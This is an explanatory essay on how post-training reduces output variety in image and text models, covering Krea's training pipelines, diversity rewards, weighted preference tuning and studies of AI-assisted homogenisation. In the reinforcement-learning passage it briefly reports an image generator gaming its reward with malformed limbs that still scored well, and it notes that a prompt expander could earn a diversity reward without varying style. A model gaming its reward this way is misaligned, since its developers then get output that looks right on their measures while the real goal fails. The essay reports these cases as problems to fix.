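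*Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* quotes a one-line summary of Krea's view of training: "Pre-training is all about mode coverage, post-training is all about mode collapsing." During pretraining, the model should see as many styles, objects and places as possible, including ugly pictures, as long as the captions describe what is wrong with them.

Ugly pictures are useful to keep in the training data because many users write a negative prompt, a list of things to avoid, such as blur or extra fingers. Classifier-free guidance normally pushes the picture away from the model's estimate without a prompt. When there is a negative prompt, the software uses the model's estimate for that prompt instead, which pushes the picture away from the listed faults. This works only if the model has learned what the faults look like.

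Post-training then moves the model towards the part of its range that its developers want. Krea also calls this mode collapse, but uses the term for a deliberate choice rather than an unwanted side effect.

Krea complained that most developers let an average of people's preferences decide a model's style. It gave the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. A model could learn either taste from that user's choices alone. If developers pool the choices, the model learns a compromise that suits neither person, much as a single reward can favour a picture that is nobody's first choice. Krea wanted broad data for things with a right answer, such as anatomy and legible text, but not for taste.

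So Krea collected preferences that followed one artistic direction. *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a summary of Krea's post, gives the fullest account of the process:

1. Krea looked for a model with no house style yet. It considered most open models too "baked", meaning that their developers had already tuned them heavily. Black Forest Labs supplied flux-dev-raw, a pretrained checkpoint whose pictures were rougher but much more varied.
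2. Krea fine-tuned this checkpoint on pictures that its team had picked by hand, and added some output from its own earlier model, Krea 1, to make training more stable.
3. People who knew the model's strengths and weaknesses then chose between pairs of its pictures. Krea used these choices for several rounds of preference tuning, with a variant of a method called TPO.

Krea used fewer than a million samples for all of post-training. It found that more data made training steadier, but careful selection mattered most. It also found that fitting the model closely to a few styles often worked better than aiming for broad appeal, and was easier to manage.

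Black Forest Labs had already trained the checkpoint to imitate pictures made with guidance, so it needed only one estimate where guidance normally needs two. Krea therefore had to write its own training objective to fine-tune it.

### Did it work?

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that people preferred the model to earlier open models and liked it about as much as the closed FLUX1.1 [pro]. This suggests that Krea's taste was popular, but doesn't show that the model's output is varied.

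*The rise of opinionated models* describes a small outside test comparing FLUX.1 Krea with OpenAI's image generator. Its author first tried vague prompts, but the models produced different subjects, which made the difference in style hard to see. The author then had Claude describe three photographs and gave the descriptions to both models. OpenAI's portrait had the familiar shiny skin and blurred background, while Krea's looked more like an ordinary snapshot. This is slight evidence, since one person judged only three comparisons, but it is consistent with what Krea set out to do.

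Guo and colleagues' test of requests for unattractive effects is better evidence. FLUX.1 Krea followed these requests far more often than Flux Dev, Black Forest Labs' own tuned model, so it was better at avoiding the polished look when a user asked.

None of this shows whether ten portraits from FLUX.1 Krea differ from one another more than ten from Flux Dev do. Black Forest Labs describes the model as both "opinionated" and diverse, but these qualities are in tension. A model fitted to one team's taste may just have a different default style, perhaps a narrower one. Variety could still increase across the market if many companies trained models to different tastes, because users could switch between them. *The rise of opinionated models* predicts something like this as post-training gets cheaper.

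### Krea 2: choosing data for range

By 2026 Krea wanted a single model to cover many looks. When it announced Krea 2, it said it was aiming for technology that was "raw, flexible, unopinionated, and unconstrained", almost the opposite of its pitch for the previous year's model.

In the conference talk *Training Krea 2*, Lee (2026), one of the model's developers, said it was meant for users such as a studio starting a project, which may not know what it wants and needs to see different ideas. Lee thought the large labs' models were excellent for someone who needs one dependable picture, such as for a birthday card. He suspected that the labs had narrowed their models to make them reliable, since the safest way to draw a person is to put someone average in the middle of the frame. In an example Krea chose itself, he showed four pictures of a burning skull from OpenAI's model, all orange and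 similarly composed, beside four quite different ones from Krea 2.

*Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes how they trained the model. Most of the measures meant to protect its range of outputs concern the data.

They removed AI-generated pictures from the pretraining set with classifiers they built themselves. Even a small share of such pictures biased the model's output, which they attributed to synthetic images being easier to learn. Lee called synthetic data "sticky" in his talk. Training on another model's pictures quickly produces attractive results, but the new model also picks up the other model's look. Olmo 3 Think, a language model, probably lost variety in a similar way, by imitating two other language models.

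Krea used scores for quality and attractiveness only to discard extremely poor images, not to show the model more of the high-scoring ones. Lee gave the example of a low-resolution picture from an old cathode-ray television, a look that some people want but a standard scorer would mark down. A cut-off at the bottom still removes some deliberate effects, but far fewer than a threshold like LAION's 6.5, which almost no Cubist painting passed.

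Other images caused problems because their captions were incomplete. Krea's captioning model would describe the subject of a painting but not the frame or the white wall it hung on. A generator trained on such pairs learns to include the wall when the prompt is "a painting of a tree". Krea tried to correct the captions and, when that failed, removed these pictures or used them less often. A house style could develop in the same way if the training images have soft lighting that the captions never mention, because the model would learn to add it even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

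Krea added a stage it calls midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning, using pictures from sources it had chosen for their styles. To stop common subjects from crowding out rare ones, it sorted the pictures by content into nested clusters and sampled from the clusters instead of the whole pool.

Suppose a pool holds a million glossy portraits and 10,000 linocut prints, and the developers need 10,000 pictures. A random draw would contain about 99 linocuts, while an equal draw from the two clusters would contain 5,000. Krea has not published its proportions. Fully equal sampling would probably go too far, but any move toward it gives rare styles more influence.

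Sampling by cluster can also miss individual subjects, such as one athlete in a cluster of thousands. Krea therefore took the most prominent 90% of English Wikipedia articles, removed subjects that nobody could draw, and searched its captions for the remaining five million or so. It then favoured pictures of the rarer subjects. Lee said he did not know how much this had helped.

### Tuning without losing the range

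After midtraining, Krea fine-tuned separate versions of the model on small, hand-picked datasets for different visual domains, then merged them into one. It then preference-tuned the merged model, first on many automatically produced pairs and then only on choices by its own annotators.

Here the developers ran into a known weakness of direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair of a preferred picture w and a rejected picture l, DPO minimises

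loss = −ln σ(m), where m = β × [ln(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l) / π_ref(l))]

and σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). The loss falls as the margin m grows, and the margin depends only on how the two pictures' probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose a model with only a few possible outputs starts by giving each picture in a pair a probability of 10%. If tuning changes these to 15% and 3%, the preferred picture is five times as likely as the rejected one. If tuning changes them to 5% and 1%, the ratio is the same and so is the loss. But in that case 14 percentage points have moved to outputs that nobody compared.

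Lee and colleagues found that training made both the preferred and the rejected picture less likely, the rejected one more so. The model drifted from what it had learned in pretraining, and fine-grained visual faults appeared. Their modified version of DPO, STPO, changes the formula and adds a term to the loss to limit the drift. They have not published the formula. Less drift should also protect variety, since the model's range of styles comes from pretraining, but they offer STPO as a remedy for the faults and report no measurement of its effect on variety.

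The final stage was reinforcement learning with four rewards:

- One reward model estimates how attractive people would find the picture. Krea trained it on pairwise choices, with the Bradley–Terry model described earlier.
- For prompt following, a judge model breaks each prompt into separate requirements and checks the picture against them.
- Another reward covers the accuracy of any text in the picture.
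- A further model looks for structural errors such as extra fingers. Krea added it because the generator had learned to make pictures that looked right at a glance and scored well despite malformed limbs.

Lee and colleagues call the reward for attractiveness the main driver of this stage. None of the four rewards encourages variety. Evidence from other image models suggests that tuning hard towards an attractiveness score narrows the output, and that an in-house reward model would only change which look dominates. The other rewards should reduce this narrowing, as adding a reward for matching the prompt did for Flow-GRPO, but nothing at this stage directly protects variety in the image model. Krea put that protection in the software that writes the prompts.

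### How the prompt expander collapsed

Krea 2 learned from long, detailed captions, but users type short requests, so Krea trained its own prompt expander to bridge the gap.

Krea fine-tuned an open language model to expand short requests into full captions. To make the training pairs, it had another model shorten real captions the way a hurried user might, and it included extra examples of artistic images. Krea then used reinforcement learning, in which the language model wrote several expansions of one request, the image model drew them, and reward models scored the pictures. Other checks tested whether each expansion stayed faithful to the request.

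With these rewards alone, an expander can settle on one safe style that scores well for every request. To prevent this, Krea added a reward that increased when the pictures for the same request differed more from each other, as measured by DINOv3, an image-embedding model from Meta. Krea also tried reducing the weight of this reward during training, but the expander's pictures quickly became less varied once the weight was too small, so it kept the reward active throughout.

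A small calculation shows why the collapse could be so abrupt. Suppose an expander can choose between a glossy look, with a quality score of 0.80, and a grainy one, with 0.75. Two pictures with the same look have an embedding distance of 0 and two with different looks have a distance of 0.5. If a share p of the pictures is glossy, the average quality is 0.75 + 0.05p, and the average distance between two random pictures is 2p(1 − p) × 0.5, or p(1 − p). With a weight of λ on diversity, training maximises

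0.75 + 0.05p + λp(1 − p)

and the best share of glossy pictures is 0.5 + 0.025/λ, up to a limit of 100%.

| Weight on diversity (λ) | Best share of glossy pictures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.2 | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 75% |
| 0.06 | 92% |
| 0.05 or less | 100% |

Halving the weight from 0.2 to 0.1 makes only a moderate difference, but halving it again removes the grainy look. These numbers are invented, and Krea has not published its formula or weights. The right weight depends on the gap in quality scores. If the grainy look scored 0.70, it would disappear at any weight of 0.1 or less.

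This reward fixes the problem with scoring pictures one at a time. It scores the whole group, so each extra glossy picture adds less to the score.

The expander could earn the diversity reward without varying style, because DINOv3 also responds to objects and layout. For example, it could rearrange the furniture and keep the same lighting. The reward also compares only pictures made from the same request, so the expander could score well by giving every request the same eight looks, which regular users would come to recognise.

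### Style references

Many users cannot describe a visual style in words, so Krea also built a system that takes the style from reference images. A user supplies one or more images, sets how strongly each one influences the result, and can blend them. A separate control sets how much the pictures in a batch vary.

The hard part is separating style from subject. If the reference is a watercolour of a boat, the user wants the washes of colour and not the boat. Training data that shows the same style with different subjects is scarce. Lee and colleagues say they trained this part of the system without such labelled pairs and then tuned it on preferences, but they give no details of the method.

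Style references widen the range a user can reach, but they don't help someone who types "a portrait" and expects to be surprised. The expander handles that case.

### How varied is Krea 2?

Krea is unusually open about its methods, but it sells the model, and its report contains almost no measurements of diversity. Lee and colleagues do not compare Krea 2 with other models on within-prompt diversity, or show how much variety each training stage removed and how much the diversity reward added. They do report that Krea 2 ranks among the top ten models on the Artificial Analysis text-to-image leaderboard, but that leaderboard measures the quality of images rather than their variety.

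The one set of outside measurements covers a faster version called Krea 2 Turbo, and it shows little variety. An independent developer who goes by F16 gave Turbo ten prompts and ran each with 16 different samples of starting noise. *Krea 2 Turbo — SDA Diversity LoRA (v1.0)* reports that "a cat sitting on a windowsill" produced the same tabby-and-white cat 16 times, and "a photo of a woman" produced 16 studio headshots with the same framing. The average embedding distance between pictures for the same prompt was 0.03.

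F16 blames distillation, the training that lets Turbo make a picture in eight steps. This is plausible because Krea used a form of distribution matching, the type of distillation that reduced variety in Wang and colleagues' tests. Krea chose it because it was simple to tune and needed no extra data. But F16 compared Turbo with Krea 2 Raw, which Krea says had neither distillation nor post-training, so some of the sameness could come from preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Separating the causes would require testing the model after reinforcement learning but before distillation.

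F16's sample code also sends the user's words to the image model without Krea's expander. In Krea's own product, the expander may turn "a cat sitting on a windowsill" into 16 different scenes. If so, much of the variety users see comes from the prompts, and a company that downloads only the image model won't get that variety.

F16 then trained a small addition to Turbo to bring the variety back. The method makes two noisy versions of one picture, each with a different sample of noise. Raw and Turbo each estimate the clean picture from each version, and the difference between a model's two estimates gives a direction in embedding space. Training rewards Turbo when its direction matches Raw's. In effect, this retrains Turbo to make different pictures from different noise.

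This raised the average distance by 85%, from 0.030 to 0.055, while the score from the reward model HPS-v2.1 stayed at 0.299. Prompt following did not change measurably. The addition must be active only in the first two of the eight steps, because it ruins the pictures if left on. This agrees with the earlier finding that most of the variety disappears in a distilled model's first step. F16 warns that anatomical errors may become more common. Raw has no matching score, so the share of the lost variety that returned is unknown.

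Krea has since moved on to Krea 3 and published a technical report on it. A blurb in Krea's *flux 3* describes the report as covering a model for fast, cheap image editing. Krea advertises that the model changes only what the user asks for. gen-ai.news' *Krea launched Krea 3 for fast and precise image editing* (2026) adds that customers can train it on a particular product, person or style. Someone changing the background of a shoe advertisement wants the shoe to stay the same, so Krea 3 doesn't test whether Krea's methods for increasing variety keep working.

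### Rewarding unusual stories

A company that works with text can build variety into preference tuning itself. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) showed how in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, a collaboration between researchers at Midjourney and in academia. Ordinary DPO gives every pair of a preferred and a rejected story the same weight. They multiply the loss for each pair by the preferred story's deviation, written δ, which measures how much it differs from the other stories written for the same prompt:

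loss = −δ × ln σ(m)

Suppose five people write stories for a prompt, four about a lighthouse keeper and one about a heist. Each lighthouse story has a distance of 0.1 from each of the other three and 0.6 from the heist story. The heist story's deviation is 0.6, and each lighthouse story's is (3 × 0.1 + 0.6) / 4, or 0.225. If each of the five is the preferred story in one pair, the heist story gets 40% of the total weight under the new loss, instead of the usual 20%.

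The method gives extra weight to rare stories only if readers preferred them to another story, so a strange but bad story gains nothing. It also works against typicality bias.

Chung and colleagues trained models on stories posted in reply to writing prompts on Reddit, where readers vote for the ones they like. They measured deviation by meaning, by style or by both. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote stories about as varied as the human-written ones in the data set and similar in quality to those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the best tuned models in the comparison. The weighting lowered quality only slightly, and a test with human readers supported the results.

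This is stronger evidence than most because the model matched a varied human source in diversity. Many studies show only that a method beats a collapsed model, which is easy. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are now old models, and short stories for a Reddit forum are a limited kind of fiction. A company would have to check whether the gain holds for its own material and for a larger model.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) changes which pairs the model trains on instead of how much each pair counts. The model writes many answers to each prompt, and software picks a rare answer from the good ones as the preferred example and a common answer from the poor ones as the rejected example. This method needs no human-written stories, because the model writes all the candidates. But a model that has already collapsed will write few rare answers, while Chung and colleagues'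 approach can teach it stories it would hardly ever have written.

The company with the product-description tool could apply the weighted loss to the human-written descriptions that serve as its baseline. Many of these describe similar products, so software can measure how unusual each one is. When a customer edits a draft, the edited text and the draft form a preference pair. The company would need permission to train on this material. It should leave out the tool's unedited output, because training on it would make the new model write like the old one.

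Companies that sell fiction or brand-writing tools have published much less about their training than Krea has, so the case for a company training its own text model rests mainly on research like this, not on results from products.

### What each route requires

The cheapest form of training is an adapter, usually a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. The company leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA of rank 32 builds the correction by multiplying a 4,096 by 32 grid by a 32 by 4,096 grid, so the company trains about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many.

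| Route | Example | Training data | Computing | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | F16's addition to Krea 2 Turbo | 109 images | One 48 GB graphics processor for about two hours | One style, or one specific fault |
| Post-training an untuned model | FLUX.1 Krea | Fewer than a million selected samples | Not known | The default style and the response to requests |
| Training from scratch | Krea 2 | Billions of images | A large cluster | Everything, including the range of styles the model knows |

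An adapter is often enough for a company that wants its own consistent look. Training an adapter on one style narrows the output towards that style, so it does little for general variety. A company can train several adapters and have its software pick one for each request. This works like the dice in the previous section, but with looks that the base model may not produce from a description. F16's adapter is an exception because it targets variety directly, but it needed an untuned relative of the model to learn from.

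Post-training takes more resources, mostly people's time. Krea's annotators had to know the model well, and someone had to decide what good work looks like. Lee remarked that methods and code change all the time but good data keeps its value, and a company can reuse the same selected pictures and preferences when a better starting model appears.

A company that trains a model from scratch has to do much of what a lab does. Krea 2 has 17 named authors. Lee spoke of two to ten billion images and of 30 to 40 filters and classifiers for sorting them, and the records describing the images take up 208 terabytes. Runs on fewer than 128 graphics processors were stable, but none of the largest runs lasted more than 24 hours without a crash. Krea still used some components from other developers, including a Qwen model to process prompts and parts of Qwen and FLUX to convert images to and from their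 compressed form.

### Why the starting checkpoint matters

For most companies, the practical choice is which open model to start from. Krea objects to starting from "baked" models, which are already finished and polished. The formula for preference tuning supports this objection because it multiplies the effect of the reward by the starting model's probabilities, so a style that model rarely produces needs a larger reward to become common.

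Suppose a company wants half of a model's pictures to be woodcuts when the user names no style. An untuned model makes woodcuts 2% of the time, and a heavily tuned one makes them once in 100,000 pictures. With β = 0.05, woodcuts need a reward advantage of 0.05 × ln 49, or about 0.19, if the company starts from the untuned model. If it starts from the tuned one, they need 0.05 × ln 99,999, or about 0.58, which is roughly three times as much.

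Training may also miss rare styles such as woodcuts, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. In 1,000 sample pictures, the untuned model would make about 20 woodcuts, while the tuned model would have a 1% chance of making at least one.

Supervised fine-tuning avoids this difficulty because the company supplies the woodcuts. But a small set of examples has to overcome everything the model learned from earlier tuning, including habits the examples don't address. fal, a company that hosts image models, trained adapters for FLUX.1 [dev] and FLUX.1 Krea on the same pictures. The FLUX.1 [dev] portraits were too shiny and had creases that weren't in the original face. The FLUX.1 Krea portraits looked more like the person and had more varied clothes and backgrounds. fal earns money from offering both models, and it showed only a few examples. FLUX.1 Krea is also a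 tuned model, so the result suggests that a starting model's particular habits matter, not just whether it has been tuned.

A company that can get only a tuned model can still restore some variety by training it further, but it will probably need more data, and more varied data, than it would to get the same result from a base model. Olmo 3's Instruct version regained some variety when its developers fine-tuned it on new data, although later training stages removed it again.

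Krea recommends training an adapter for Krea 2 on Raw and then using it with Turbo. This is possible because the two models have the same structure, so an adapter trained on one fits the other. The adapter learns its style without interference from Turbo's tendencies, and customers still get Turbo's speed. The images probably also keep some of Turbo's sameness, because Turbo still sets the composition in the early steps. A company that wants both variety and speed should test the combination with many different noise samples before release.

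## Are application companies better placed than labs to fix it?

Krea changed the look of its pictures by choosing its own data and raters, and some people expect other product companies to follow. They argue that a general model needs one default that everyone can accept, while a company with a specialised product can choose a taste. They also say that product companies learn which drafts their users keep, that labs compete on tests that don't reward variety, and that tuning a model is getting cheaper. Most of this is at least partly true, but it supports the claim that application companies can offer a different style more strongly than the claim that they will offer a wider range of styles.

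### Choosing a taste

The commentator who compared FLUX.1 Krea with OpenAI's image generator in 2025 was arguing for "opinionated" models, on the grounds that nobody likes art designed by a committee. Image models had already stopped making embarrassing mistakes such as extra fingers, the commentator argued, so their makers would now compete on taste. The commentator also predicted that animation studios would train models for their own exclusive use and that text models would specialise in a similar way.

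Foundation Capital's *There will be no god model* argues that a lab has to stay good at many tasks, while an application company can tune a model for the one job it cares about. Foundation Capital invests in start-ups and quotes the founder of one it has backed, so it has a stake in the conclusion. The essay is also about how well a model does a job, which is different from how varied its output is.

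The point about taste is correct but limited. Suppose again that 80% of people prefer glossy portraits and 20% prefer matte ones. A lab that must choose one default will choose glossy, and a small company can then sell matte portraits to the other 20%.

A general model doesn't need a single default. It could make one in five portraits matte when the prompt doesn't specify a finish. Labs' models settle on one look largely because of how labs tune them, and if an application company tunes its model in the same way towards a taste for matte, its subscribers will get matte portraits every time.

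### What a product learns from its users

Foundation Capital's best example is Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. Cursor can track whether programmers accept its suggestions and whether the code is still there later. A writing tool could record which drafts its users publish, rewrite or delete. A lab that only sells access to a model usually sees the request and the answer, but not what the customer does next. Labs that have their own products, such as ChatGPT, have some of this information too.

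It is less clear that the information helps with variety. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 writers to produce 300 short essays. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with suggestions available from GPT-3, a base model, and a third with suggestions available from InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback. The InstructGPT essays were more alike than the others and made fewer distinct points, while GPT-3 had no significant effect. The difference in similarity was small, with a score of 0.166 for InstructGPT and 0.154 for writers working alone.

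Writers accepted 70% of InstructGPT's suggestions and 71% of GPT-3's, but only InstructGPT made their essays less varied. A company that tracked only its acceptance rate would have missed this effect.

Acceptance rates could make matters worse, because they score one draft at a time, as a reward model does. Suppose users of the product-description tool keep 62% of the drafts that open by promising a better morning and 60% of those that open with the clay. If the tool writes 1,000 descriptions a day, half of each kind, the company will need about ten days to be fairly sure that the difference is real. If it then acts on this data by using only the more popular opening, every mug description will start the same way.

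Edits are more informative. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two trials in which people wrote a short story or a sales pitch for a camera, half of them with an assistant based on GPT-5 Mini. Most people with the assistant asked for at least one full draft. The first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another, by embedding measures, than the texts people submitted. A company that stores both versions can see what people change to make a draft their own, and could train on those changes with permission.

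A company can also look at everything its users make, which no user can do. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, examined 73 websites that graduate students had built for different real businesses. Most used Lovable, which turns a plain description into a working site. The course gave marks for original design that avoided "generic AI aesthetics". There were 31 kinds of business, from taco trucks to a veterinary clinic, but the sites amounted to only about 12 distinct designs, as measured by a version of the Vendi score that gives rare designs less weight. Twenty-one of the sites, including those for a barber and a credit-card rewards app, put a banner above a grid of identical cards.

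The students gave little sign of noticing. In nine recorded sessions, they made 440 spoken judgements about their sites, and only 3.4% mentioned originality. In a survey of 58 students, those with more typical sites felt as satisfied and as much in control as the rest. Boussioux and colleagues point out that only the platform can see how the sites are distributed across users.

The count of 12 is hard to interpret without a comparison group of sites by professional designers, since small-business sites tend to look alike anyway. All the students had taken the same course, and the study can't separate the effect of the underlying model from that of Lovable's templates. Still, it suggests a problem for the argument from information. Lovable could measure the sameness at any time, but it has little reason to if its customers are equally happy with a typical site.

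### What labs and products compete on

In January 2026, a developer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was unwieldy. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that he accepted the criticism. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* quotes his explanation that OpenAI had put most of its effort into making the model "super good at intelligence, reasoning, coding, engineering". He presented this as a choice about limited resources and hoped that later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

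So at least one lab has let its model's writing get worse while working on abilities that are easier to test. The remarks are weaker evidence about variety, because the complaint was about clumsy prose, and a model can write clear prose that is just as repetitive.

Lee and colleagues at Krea blame the narrow default looks of many image generators on the push for reliability. Krea sells an alternative, so it too has an interest in this diagnosis. It also advertises that Krea 2 came second among independent labs on a public leaderboard, so it competes for the same kind of side-by-side win.

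Side-by-side tests do little to prevent narrowing, since automatic judges strongly preferred tuned models' stories even as those stories became more alike. Application companies face similar tests. An advertising tool's success depends on the clicks each advertisement gets, and a portrait app's success depends on whether the user saves the picture. Two advertising companies that both tune for clicks could easily arrive at the same style without either being able to tell from its own data.

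Labs can also change course, as DeepSeek's v3.2 and some of Anthropic's 2026 models did in Parikh's one-word test.

### Cheaper tuning

According to the argument for opinionated models, more of them should appear as the cost of post-training falls. A single developer can already use the cheapest method, as F16's two-hour adapter for Krea 2 Turbo showed. But Foundation Capital, which would gain from a boom in specialised models, advises most young companies to rent models. It reasons that a specialised model may not be worthwhile for a task that runs a thousand times, but can pay for itself when the task runs millions of times.

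Money is only one obstacle. Labs rarely release a model they haven't already tuned heavily, and the time of people with good judgement isn't getting cheaper.

Costs have fallen mainly for training a model towards one style. Cheaper training should therefore lead to more products with a look of their own, as the argument implies, but it helps much less when a company wants one product to have many looks.

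### What labs have done about it

A lab can change the pretraining data or add a reward for variety, and every product built on the model would benefit.

Anthropic's best-documented remedy, an add-on described in its *Frontend Design*, doesn't use that power. The add-on becomes active when a user asks Claude to build a website or an app screen. Before writing any code, Claude is supposed to settle on a purpose, an audience and a definite style, such as brutalist, luxury or retro-futuristic. It should also avoid standard fonts, purple gradients and generic components. The copy of the instructions in *Frontend Design* on skills.sh asks Claude to work like the design lead of a studio that gives every client a distinct look. According to Playbooks, a site that lists such add-ons, Anthropic calls the problem "distributional convergence", because models draw from the most probable part of what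 they have learned.

Anthropic also sells a design product, Claude Design. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* found that the product's instructions include a similar list of things to avoid: heavy use of gradient backgrounds, rounded boxes with a coloured left border, and the fonts Inter, Roboto, Arial and Fraunces. When the writer asked for a site, Claude Design picked three fonts that weren't on the list.

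This helps people who want something distinctive but don't know how to ask for it. But these are ordinary written instructions, and any application company could write its own. Anthropic is acting here as an application company that also owns the model.

A list of things to avoid may also just replace one habit with another. Models that avoided ketchup mostly chose mustard. Inter appeared on half of the students' websites, so it is a sensible font to ban. But the list also bans Fraunces, a decorative typeface that a designer might pick because it doesn't look like Inter, which may mean that Fraunces had already become a common substitute. If every user's copy of Claude works from the same list, the next-best fonts could become overused too. Software that picked a style at random before each job would avoid this.

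### Many narrow products or one wide one

Opinionated models are supposed to create a market in which every product has its own style. But a user who types "a portrait" ten times into one product wants a wide range of pictures from it. Variety across products and variety within one product need different measurements, as a made-up market with ten equally popular products shows. The numbers are average embedding distances between two pictures made for the same request.

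| Market | Two pictures from one product | Two pictures from different products | Two pictures from anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten products, each with its own style | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Ten products with nearly the same style | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.145 |
| One product with a wide range | 0.55 | – | 0.55 |

Two random pictures come from the same product 10% of the time, so the total for the first market is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.60, or 0.55. Someone who surveyed all the pictures online would find the first and last markets equally varied, but a subscriber to one product would find them very different, because in the first market their own pictures all look alike.

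Separate products may still produce similar output, because many rent the same few models, and models from different labs often give similar answers. Adding a new interface and a line in the prompt about the company's "voice" may not move the output far from the model's default. A company that tunes an open model on its own examples has a better chance of producing a distinct style.

The first market is still worth having. An animation studio wants its films to look like its own, and it loses nothing if its model can't imitate a rival's style. Such a model does little for someone who is looking for ideas and doesn't yet know which style they want.

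### Better for each writer, narrower for all

Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, argue that much of the disagreement about AI and culture comes from confusing novelty, a property of a single work, with diversity, a property of a group of works. A tool can increase either one while reducing the other.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence adventure story. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0%. The least creative writers gained the most, and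 the most creative gained almost nothing.

The stories written with access to AI were also more alike. On a 100-point scale, each story's similarity to its group's average rose by 0.9 points with access to one AI idea and 0.7 points with access to five. These increases are small in absolute terms, but unaided stories' scores spanned only about 8 points. Writers tended to stay close to the idea they received.

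Later work mostly supports this. *Epitome* (2025) repeated the experiment in Chinese with 31 writers and found a similar pattern, though the sample was very small. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a comparison in which each human-written essay added two to eight times as much variety to the collection as each GPT-4 essay. In Jo and Raghavan's trials, the texts written with AI were significantly more alike on 19 of 28 embedding tests.

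Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. A writer who uses the tool gets a better story but makes everyone's stories a little less distinctive, and other people bear nearly all of that loss. No single writer has a reason to give up the tool, or to pay extra for one that would keep the whole collection varied. A company that sells to individual writers therefore earns little by offering such a tool.

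The harm depends on how many people use the same tool. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, express this in a formula. If a share x of people use the tool, the average distance between two works is

(1 − x)² × D_H + x² × D_A + 2x(1 − x) × D_HA

D_H is the average distance between two unaided works, D_A between two works made with the tool, and D_HA between one of each. Suppose these are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7, so that the tool has a narrow style that differs from what people write alone. Variety is 0.6 when nobody uses the tool, about 0.62 when one person in six does, 0.55 when half do, and 0.2 when everybody does. A small company with a strong house style can therefore add to the variety of the whole market, but the same style reduces variety if most people adopt its product.

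Nguyen and colleagues collected short stories and scientific hypotheses from online workers, then calculated, rather than observed, the effects of each level of AI use. Copying the AI's answer gave the largest gains in quality and took the least effort, but it also caused the steepest loss of variety.

A tool that drew on five models and many personas kept the collection more varied than a single model did in most settings. Letting people write the final version also helped. When the AI supplied ideas and people did the writing, hypotheses were more varied than those written without AI, and stories were only slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and the AI did the writing, variety was lower. Boussioux and colleagues summarise earlier research as suggesting the opposite, that AI ideas cause most of the loss of variety and AI polishing causes little. The tasks and interfaces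 differed, so a company would have to test its own product.

Application companies do have an advantage here, since they decide which parts of a text the user writes and which the model writes. A writing tool could show five openings and leave the rest to the user, without changing the model. But many customers pay for a writing tool so that they don't have to write.

### When buyers do want variety

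Sameness hurts some buyers directly. A game studio that orders 500 characters sees all of them, and so do its players. A publisher or an advertising agency would also notice if everything it put out started to sound alike. The shops that use the product-description tool compete with one another, so each has a reason to care whether its descriptions resemble a rival's.

Jo and Raghavan promised some people a bonus if their text was among the most original, and others a bonus for technical quality, which everyone could earn. Among people with the assistant, the originality bonus made the camera pitches more varied on 6 of 7 embedding measures. The short stories differed in the same direction on most measures, but the groups were half the size and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

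People with the originality bonus kept using the assistant but copied less from it. In their median camera pitch, 67% of short phrases came from the AI, compared with 87% in the group paid for quality. Much of the gain seems to have come from their own edits, and technical quality fell modestly. Their texts were still less varied than those of people who wrote alone. A larger bonus might have closed the gap, but the trial didn't test one.

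### Can competition restore variety?

*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) uses game theory to study markets where each kind of answer has a value, but a producer earns less when others make the same kind. In the model, everyone wants the same thing from a tool, and each tool has a fixed ranking of possible answers. Users can make lower-ranked answers more common, for instance by raising the temperature, but never more common than higher-ranked ones.

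Suppose two writers sell coffee jokes made with the same tool. Readers will pay 3 in total for puns and 2 for dry one-liners, and if both writers produce the same kind, they split the money. A writer without a rival would write only puns. If two competing writers both write only puns, they earn 1.5 each, and either could earn 2 by switching to one-liners. The market settles when each writes puns 80% of the time, because both kinds then earn 1.8 on average and neither writer can gain by changing.

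Competition makes the result more varied, but still less varied than would be best for readers and writers together. On average, the two writers meet demand worth 3.6, compared with 3.0 if they wrote only puns. They would meet demand worth 3.8 if each wrote puns 60% of the time. They write puns more often than that because each writer counts everything a pun earns, including money the other writer would otherwise have earned.

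Raghavan proves that this pattern is general. More competitors, or a heavier penalty for similarity, increase variety, but never to the level that would be best overall. The market still achieves at least half of the best possible total. When many people compete, a tool that is best for a lone user can lose customers to a worse but more distinctive one.

To test this, Raghavan had six small open language models play Scattergories, a game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and score best if nobody else gives the same answer. Llama 3.1 was the best choice for a single player, with 92% valid answers against 68% for Phi-3.5. With more players, Phi-3.5 did better. At higher temperatures it found many different correct answers, while much of Llama's extra variety came from wrong answers. When simulated players could choose between the two, most chose Phi-3.5 once the game had enough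 players.

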